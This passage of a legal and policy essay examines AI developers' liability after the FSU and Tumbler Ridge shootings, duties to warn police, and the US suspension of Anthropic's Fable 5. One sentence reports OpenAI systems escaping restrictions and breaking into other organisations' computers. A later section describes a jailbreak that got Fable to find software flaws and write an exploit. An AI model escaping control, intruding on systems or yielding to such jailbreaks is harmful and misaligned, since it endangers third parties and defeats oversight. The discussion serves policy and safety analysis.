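A federal judge returned the suit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, claiming that the company has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). He relied partly on recent incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their restrictions and broke into other organisations' computers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General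 seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Those incidents may show poor control of AI agents, but they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT answered one student in April 2025.

### What a criminal case would require

Uthmeier had already announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it.

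But ChatGPT isn't a person, and in Florida even a person isn't guilty of someone else's crime just for giving useful advice. Jurors must normally find that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen and did something to assist it. A shop assistant who answers a customer's question about a gun isn't guilty of murder just because the customer later kills someone with it. A human in ChatGPT's position would therefore be guilty only if he knew about the plan and wanted it to succeed.

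To convict a company of a crime, prosecutors generally have to show that an employee or executive committed the offence while working for the company and at least partly for its benefit. No one has publicly alleged that anybody at OpenAI knew of the FSU plan beforehand, let alone wanted it carried out. A court would need a new rule to treat the program as an employee and its output as proof of intent.

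Manslaughter by culpable negligence looks more plausible because it doesn't require an intention to kill. Prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI showed a reckless disregard for human life and that this caused the deaths. Reckless disregard is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, and prosecutors would face all the same difficulties with causation as Joshi.

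Florida has tried something similar before. In 1999, it charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over a plane crash that killed 110 people. Prosecutors dropped those charges two years later when the company accepted a plea deal on a lesser hazardous waste charge. Even then, prosecutors could point to dangerous cargo that SabreTech's own workers had mishandled.

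In OpenAI's case, the evidence would have to come from inside the company. Uthmeier's office has subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes, as well as its organisation charts. These could show who was responsible for safety and what they had been told. If a memo showed that an executive rejected a cheap fix after staff warned of likely deaths, it would be far more damaging than anything in the gunman's conversations. OpenAI says it is not responsible for the shooting, according to Fortune (2026).

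Section 230 could also be an obstacle for the state here, if it covers generated text at all. The law makes an exception for federal criminal cases but not for state ones.

Ikner's lawyer has said that the investigation and the chatbot logs complicate the murder case against him, but the judge disagreed, according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting made his first in-person* (2026).

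## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: must the developer warn the police?

About eight months before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, OpenAI staff reviewed the attacker's ChatGPT account. OpenAI banned her but did not tell the police. The review makes it harder for OpenAI to say it could not have known what she was planning, as it says of the Florida State University gunman.

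### What OpenAI has confirmed and what it disputes

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school before shooting herself.

About two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and human reviewers had considered banning her and referring her to the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After her name became public, the company found a second account of hers, which its system for detecting returning users had missed. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler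 Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports police confirmation that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not reporting the first account.

The plaintiffs and OpenAI dispute how the company decided whether to warn the police. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that the plaintiffs claim two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), plaintiffs also allege that company leaders vetoed the recommendation and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. That denial does not address whether staff recommended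 a report, and OpenAI has confirmed that it considered making one.

The plaintiffs say the ban was easy to evade. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, they claim that an OpenAI help page told people with deactivated accounts how to register again immediately with another email address. If they are right, OpenAI told banned users how to get around its own safeguard. The company declined to comment on specific allegations, though O'Leary promised better detection of people who return. Email addresses are a poor basis for a ban because anyone can get a new one in minutes. Checking identity documents would work better, but hundreds of millions of people would have to hand theirs over to keep out a few.

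OpenAI's lawyers argue that the conversations gave little sign of the attack. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports their claims that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that the shooter's use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. The first claim helps OpenAI, because it suggests the target was hard to foresee. The second is weaker, since a person may write less because she has finished planning. It also confirms that she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban.

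### Forty-one lawsuits in California

Families and survivors filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in a California federal court in April 2026. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that school staff and students brought 30 more in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September. It, too, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The local school district is also suing, and by November there were 41 cases.

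OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involved the province's police, mental-health care, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also said that under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules, some families could recover little more than funeral costs even if they won.

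On 18 November, OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. It also repeats its argument from the Florida cases that ChatGPT isn't a product. On 17 December, Corley was due to hear the request to move the cases.

CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December the judge ordered the release of the chat logs, which OpenAI wanted to keep sealed. She allowed narrow redactions, including of operational guidance on weapons. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. Outsiders should therefore be able to check much of what each side says about the conversations, though not what the reviewers thought of them in June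 2025.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, to find out whether ChatGPT's use of personal information could have influenced the attacker's behaviour. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the commissioner's order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### What the company knew about the user

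Some of the claims are like those in Florida. For example, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT deepened Van Rootselaar's fixation on violence, and they will have to prove that this helped cause the attack. But the claim that OpenAI failed to report her to the police concerns what the company did with what it had learned about her, so it would be just as strong if ChatGPT had refused all her questions.

OpenAI's usual defences work less well against this claim. As with Joshi's claim that OpenAI should have noticed the danger, it doesn't matter whether the information was available elsewhere. The First Amendment argument is also much weaker, because a duty to report a user doesn't restrict what a chatbot may say. The duty does compel speech, but so do laws that require teachers to report suspected child abuse.

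Section 230, which limits online services' liability for other people's content, may not protect the developer either. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of a modelling website, alleging that it knew two men were using the site to find victims to rape. The appeals court that covers California let her claim continue because a duty to warn would not have required the website to remove or edit anyone's posts. The court did not decide whether the owner had such a duty, a question the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also face.

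### The general rule and the exception for therapists

American law generally doesn't require anyone to control another person or to warn of what that person might do. Someone who overhears a stranger planning a murder and tells no one is usually not liable to the victim's family. Canadian courts take a similar approach. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a party were not liable when a drunk guest drove away and injured someone.

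Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as parent and child or jailer and prisoner. The California Supreme Court added therapist and patient in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, who was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly held the student and then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her about two months later.

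The court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The same applies if the therapist should have reached that conclusion by the standards of the profession. Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

California later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day of his release. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. A state law now similarly limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

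### Whether the exception should cover OpenAI

The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI took on a therapist's duties by letting ChatGPT act as one. According to Mother Jones, they cite Altman's remark in July 2025 that young people especially use it "as a therapist, a life coach". OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That may defeat a claim under the state law, but it is a poor reason for having no duty at all, because a person who practised therapy without a licence could hardly escape responsibility to the public by saying he didn't have one.

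A better answer is that a therapist meets a patient repeatedly and is trained to judge danger, while OpenAI's reviewers read a stranger's text, perhaps for the first time, and can't ask follow-up questions. Even a therapist might have had no duty here. If Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school, *Thompson* suggests there was no identifiable victim to warn. The plaintiffs can reply that a call to the police doesn't require a named victim, but the court in *Thompson* also doubted that general warnings would do much good.

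The plaintiffs could base a duty to warn on OpenAI's control over the account instead of on a comparison with therapy. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about athletes whose coach had abused them, the California Supreme Court said judges should first look for a special relationship and then ask whether policy reasons weigh against a duty. The sport's governing body could bar the coach from competitions where he met victims, but OpenAI could bar Van Rootselaar only from ChatGPT, which she didn't need to shoot anyone.

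The policy arguments favour the plaintiffs more. Reporting takes little effort, the possible harm is enormous, and OpenAI may have been the only organisation that had seen these messages. It had also chosen to look for violent users and have people review them. If two trained reviewers concluded that the threat was credible, OpenAI's position is quite different from that of a company that only stored the messages.

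It makes sense for a duty to warn to begin when a trained person has read the conversation and concluded, or clearly should have concluded, that the user is dangerous. If every automated flag created that duty, OpenAI would have to report people whom no one had assessed. A classifier scores huge numbers of messages without anyone at the company learning what is in them, and most of its alarms are false.

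A court would also have to consider users outside North America. Some governments treat peaceful opposition as a violent threat, and a duty to report users to local police everywhere could help those governments find dissidents. Limiting the duty to countries with independent courts would avoid much of this problem, but someone would have to decide which countries qualify.

### OpenAI's threshold before and after

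OpenAI was free to report Van Rootselaar even if it had no duty to, so whether it did depended on its own threshold for reporting. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what many online services may disclose about users' messages, but it has an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. And Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes that threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In a 2025 post quoted in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent danger to others. By April 2026, the company said it does notify the police of imminent and credible risks, which made reporting a commitment but hardly changed the threshold.

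More importantly, O'Leary says OpenAI no longer expects a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before referring an account, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. Readers could not have predicted this from the published wording, which is consistent with either referring the account or not.

OpenAI was probably working with experts on the new criteria before the shooting, since O'Leary dates that work to "several months" before her letter of 26 February. If the new criteria were already in force, a second look at accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a report before the attack. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon asked in March for such a review of the past year's flagged messages. Any company that lowers its reporting threshold should review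 past cases without being asked.

Imminence is also an odd requirement for planned attacks. Eight months before a shooting, the danger isn't imminent, but that may be when help is most likely to work. If the user's area has a trained team that can talk to a teenager's family and school, a developer could alert that team on much weaker grounds than police need to break down a door.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline, so the figure could be a large increase or no increase. The figure also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous. In one reported success, OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap and murder his former girlfriend, and a court gave him eight years' probation.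 The account comes from bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian summary of a story in the German newspaper Bild. That user named his intended victim, which made the decision to report him much easier than the decision about Van Rootselaar.

Other developers can set different thresholds, so whether the police hear about someone may depend on which chatbot that person uses. Anthropic said in its 2026 report on misuse that it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but users can't tell from that phrase what would be reported.

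### Laws that require reports

A legislature could set one rule for all AI developers. After federal ministers met OpenAI in February, a cybersecurity law expert said in CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* that Canada could pass such a law. Geist, a Canadian law professor, instead wants companies to be more open about how they decide whether to warn the police, and doubts that more reporting would be wise.

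Canada already has a similar law for child pornography offences. Since 2011, internet services there have had to notify the police when they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using the service to commit one. The United States requires online services to report such material to a national clearing house. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

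Possessing a child abuse image is a crime in itself, and software can recognise known images almost perfectly. But a sentence about shooting people may come from a novelist, a frightened student or a killer. The contrast with the 200 or so violence referrals a quarter therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI neglects violence. A law that copied the child-protection rules word for word would produce far more mistaken reports.

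The European Union's Digital Services Act is a closer model. It requires a hosting service to inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life has happened or is likely to happen. But the law was written for sites that store what users post, so it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

### How many of the people flagged are planning an attack

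The main difficulty for any reporting rule is that very few users are planning an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in ten million, or 120 people, is planning an attack. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users.

The detector finds 108 of the 120 planners, but it also flags about 120,000 people who are not planning an attack. If the company sent every flag to the police, about one report in 1,100 would concern a real planner, and officers would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

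Human review greatly improves these odds. Suppose first reviewers pass on 80% of the planners they see and 1% of the others. That leaves about 86 planners and 1,200 others, or one planner in 15. A second, more thorough investigation then passes on 80% of the remaining planners and 5% of the remaining others:

| Stage | Planners | Other people | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | About 1.2 billion | One in ten million |
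| After the detector | 108 | 120,000 | One in 1,100 |
| After the first review | 86 | 1,200 | One in 15 |
| After the second review | 69 | 60 | About one in two |

More than half of the reports now concern real planners. The workload is also manageable. If each first review takes 15 minutes, 120,000 reviews take 30,000 hours, or a year's work for about 17 people.

But the company has now missed 51 of the 120 planners, some of whom it had flagged and then cleared. Any of the 51 could carry out an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge, and for those it had cleared, a record would show that a reviewer read the conversation and decided against a report. If the company loosened the second stage to pass on 90% of planners and 20% of the others, the police would hear about 78 planners and 240 other people. That is about nine more planners than before, and 180 more people who were planning nothing.

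Twenty mistaken reports for each extra planner identified may be worthwhile if the planner would have killed eight people and each mistaken report leads to a polite conversation. They are much less worthwhile if most of the extra planners would never have acted, or if the police arrive with guns drawn.

The example also probably overstates how well reviewers would perform. People who read a thousand false alarms for every true one lose concentration. They may also be misled by the same things as the detector, as Karne found with monitors that shared blind spots.

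### What mistaken reports cost

The first drawback is the loss of privacy, which happens before anyone makes a report. In the example, staff read the conversations of 120,000 people who were not planning an attack. Many of those conversations would be about the worst moments of their lives, because despair and anger can make a message look dangerous. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and requires confidentiality, but the reviewers still have to read the messages.

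A mistaken report can also do lasting damage to the person it names. In 2022, The New York Times described a San Francisco father whom Google had reported over photographs he had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A police visit can even be fatal. In 2020, an officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old woman, during a wellness check. No technology company had reported her, but reports about troubled users would lead to more of these checks.

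Finally, people who expect to be reported may stop confiding in chatbots. Someone who tells a chatbot about his violent thoughts may be looking for a reason not to act, and the chatbot can at least encourage him to seek help. Nobody gets that chance if he stays silent or moves to an open-weight model on his own computer.

There is some evidence for this effect from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that adopted mandatory duties to warn after *Tarasoff* with states that did not. He estimated that the mandatory laws increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided the subject of violence. Such a small effect is hard to separate from everything else that changes a state's murder rate, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the estimate is still a good reason not to assume that a duty to warn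 saves lives. The effect could be larger or smaller for chatbots, since users can leave them more easily than a therapist but may think less about who is reading.

### Whether a company is safer not looking

If Corley lets the cases go ahead because OpenAI had reviewed the account, other companies may conclude they are safer not reviewing accounts. The plaintiffs could hardly have brought this claim against a company that had never flagged Van Rootselaar.

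Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users of a chatbot plan 100 attacks over many years. Good monitoring flags 50 in advance and leads to reports that stop 25. The other 25 flagged attacks still happen, because a reviewer misjudged the case or the police could not act. If victims can recover $20 million for each flagged attack that happens, the company pays $500 million. A rival that does no monitoring owes nothing, even though it stopped no attacks.

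The result changes if a company is also liable for attacks that reasonable monitoring would have flagged. The rival then pays for 50 attacks, or $1 billion, so monitoring is cheaper unless it costs more than the $500 million it saves. A court can reach this result under negligence law, where liability often depends on what a defendant should have known. But the court must first find a duty, and if the duty exists only because staff reviewed the account, a company can still avoid it by having no reviewers.

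Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it screened them. In an earlier case, a service that screened nothing had escaped liability. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly so that services could moderate content without being punished for it.

A duty to warn the police would not necessarily stop companies from looking for violent users. American and Canadian laws on child abuse material require companies to report what they find but not to search for it, and OpenAI evidently searches anyway. Companies also have other reasons to look for violent users, such as protecting their reputation and keeping such people off their services. But searching for known abuse images involves few hard decisions, while every flagged conversation about violence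 creates a record that could later appear in a lawsuit.

A statute could remove the incentive to stay ignorant by requiring large chatbot services to make reasonable efforts to monitor for signs of planned mass violence. A company that did no monitoring would break the law whether or not an attack followed. Because nobody can judge every case correctly, the statute should protect a company that followed a documented review process and honestly reached the wrong conclusion, but not one whose executives overruled trained reviewers without recording a reason. If the plaintiffs' account of June 2025 is true, this distinction would be important in deciding whether such a statute protected OpenAI.

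The protection should also cover reports made in good faith, or companies would worry about lawsuits from people they wrongly reported. But protecting only reports would let a company avoid all risk by sending the police everything. Regulators should therefore check samples of both the cases a company reported and the cases it cleared. They should also publish how often reports led the police to a real danger.

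OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and to update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report would be much more useful if it included the number of accounts that human reviewers checked, as well as the number they referred to the police and what the police found.

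## Government powers: the Fable 5 suspension and the laws on frontier developers

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University began after people had died, but a government can act earlier by ordering a developer to withdraw a model or setting rules for its safeguards. In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline three days after Anthropic released it.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

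Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. that day.

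The idea that a single jailbreak caused the order comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The order did not give this reason. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why those laws applied.

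Later accounts mostly support Anthropic's inference. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials after Amazon researchers got Fable to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, confirmed that a jailbreak had prompted the government to act. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

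A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got 90 minutes' notice to take the models down and no details of the threat. But Nolan also reports a phone call in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, so he must have known roughly what worried the officials.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company, and nobody has explained the basis for the suspicion. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Without seeing that evaluation,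 outsiders can't tell how much the jailbreak contributed.

### What the jailbreak obtained

The misuse at issue was hacking, not weapons or shootings. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only finding and fixing minor flaws, which made Amazon's findings sound more harmless than they were.

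Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested reproduced the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little extra help. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak technique itself, which might also work for flaws that only Fable can find.

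Anthropic replies that the technique got only into what it calls the safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A jailbreak may therefore get a harmless request answered but still fail on anything dangerous. Anthropic gave Fable a larger margin than it gave any earlier model, which also makes false alarms about jailbreaks more likely. An outsider who gets past a refusal does not know whether the request was dangerous or only within the safety margin.

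### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says the answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the requests that the classifier blocks. CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

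On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter relied on three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to its most capable models and computing power to test them. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic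 no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic's technical fix was modest. It blocked one technique that, according to the company's own tests, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The government also gained a continuing role in Anthropic's releases, which was a larger change than the fix.

### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive answers to their questions, never the model's weights or source code. Regulators have long treated comparable cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

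Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The essay's counterexample is object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A patient person can reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce also relied on a provision about military intelligence users from particular countries, although its order covered foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

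Even if the order was lawful, it was poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak is a weakness in how a model responds, no matter who is using it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital lost access to the model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented, and in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress questioned what it meant for other developers. The president's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. At his hearing, Kessler more or less answered the members' question by saying companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they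 did not follow the scheme. That threat makes the scheme voluntary mainly in name. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing the administration's unpublished framework as a de facto licensing system whose scope remained unclear.

### Whether one jailbreak should be enough

Anthropic said that withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but evidence from other testers supports the claim. In spring 2026, US investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, posed as ordinary users and tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got usable help from each in less than 12 hours. Two of the services helped with a mass-casualty bombing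 and two with an attack on the power grid. The GAO ran too few tests to compare the services, but under a one-jailbreak rule, one success on each would be enough to withdraw all four.

The government's action on the first day is still defensible. Officials who hear on a Thursday that someone has jailbroken an unusually capable hacking model can't know by Friday whether the jailbreak is trivial. If they wait and it turns out to be serious, criminals may already have used it against hospitals or banks. That argument supports a pause of a few days while independent testers examine the report, but it becomes much weaker once they find that older models can do the same things.

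If Sacks's account is right, the government also acted because Anthropic refused to fix the problem. A developer that won't repair a serious weakness deserves much harsher treatment than one that only has a weakness. But Amodei and the officials disagreed about whether this weakness was serious, and they had no agreed scale for measuring severity.

Anthropic has since proposed one for cyberattacks, which rates jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do with other tools scores 0, whatever its other features. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak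 would probably score 0 too.

The Frontier Model Forum's similar scale is still a draft. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Whichever scale the industry adopts, someone other than the developer should apply it. When Anthropic assessed Amazon's report, it was judging a weakness in its own product while that product was off the market, though it may well have judged correctly. Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so neither would help officials judge a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent.

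### Three possible rules

A legislature could set the standard for safeguards in advance, for example by forbidding the release of any model with a known universal jailbreak. Fable would have met that standard, because thousands of hours of testing had not found such a jailbreak. The rule would target the most dangerous techniques and leave developers to fix minor ones in the ordinary way.

But a company that hires poor testers, or none, won't know of any universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found universal jailbreaks in the company's earlier systems, one of them by using a program that gradually improved a weaker attack. Anthropic used the results to strengthen its defences. If each discovery had forced Anthropic to take a model off the market, it would have had a strong reason to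 keep those testers out.

The law could instead require that a model's safeguards cost at least a set amount to break, which would reward stronger safeguards without demanding perfect ones. Independent testers would get a budget of that amount, and a model would pass if they failed to find a universal jailbreak within it. Judging by FAR.AI's results, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed with a $10,000 minimum, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed.

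The main weakness of a test based on the cost of a jailbreak is that attackers can share both the jailbreak and its cost. If 100 people split the cost of a $14,200 jailbreak, each pays $142, and if one of them posts it online, everyone else pays nothing. The cost therefore mostly measures how hard it is to find the first jailbreak. It also falls as attack programs improve, so a model that passed in January might fail in June without having changed. Regulators would have to repeat the test regularly.

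A third rule would require a documented process for finding and fixing failures. The developer would have to test its safeguards, accept reports from outsiders, rank the weaknesses and repair the serious ones within a set time. Companies can comply with this rule because it doesn't require them to stop every attack. Under such a rule, White House officials could have asked Anthropic how severe the weakness was, who had confirmed that, and when a fix was due, which would have been more useful than arguing about whether the company had refused.

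The danger is that a developer could hold regular meetings, log each report and meet its own deadlines even though anyone can break its model's safeguards for $58.

The second and third rules work best together. Every large developer should have a documented process, and its models should meet a minimum standard of resistance to jailbreaks in the areas where misuse could kill the most people. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is one attempt to set such a minimum. A government should withdraw a model only if independent testers rate a jailbreak as severe and the developer can't or won't fix it within days. Even then, it could first order the company to switch off the affected ability or restrict it to vetted users. On the evidence Anthropic has published, Fable did not meet that test, even if Amodei was wrong to refuse a quick fix.

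### What the laws require

The main laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly follow the third approach.

| Law | Main duties on misuse | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
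| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

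The European law goes furthest. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks but sets no numerical threshold for robustness.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. These powers would have given it a much clearer legal basis than Commerce had for acting against Fable, and the company could have challenged a decision in the EU's courts. But the Commission would have needed to show why withdrawal was necessary, and one jailbreak that got Fable to do what weaker models can also do would have been a poor reason.

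California's law depends more on what companies promise. A large developer must explain in a framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework or makes materially misleading statements about it. This gives the public a way to hold companies to their promises, but it also makes vague promises legally safer than precise ones. A company that takes four days to fix a serious jailbreak can be fined if it pledged to do so within three, but probably not if it pledged only to "respond appropriately".

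SB 53 doesn't require developers to report an ordinary jailbreak. The critical safety incidents they must report mostly involve actual harm or a loss of control over the model, so Amazon's finding would not have counted. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

New York has followed much of California's approach. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any AI model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban and relies on disclosure and reporting. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Audits could fix a weakness of the other state laws, under which officials learn about safeguards mainly from the companies that built them. They will be far more useful if auditors try to break the safeguards as well as read the paperwork.

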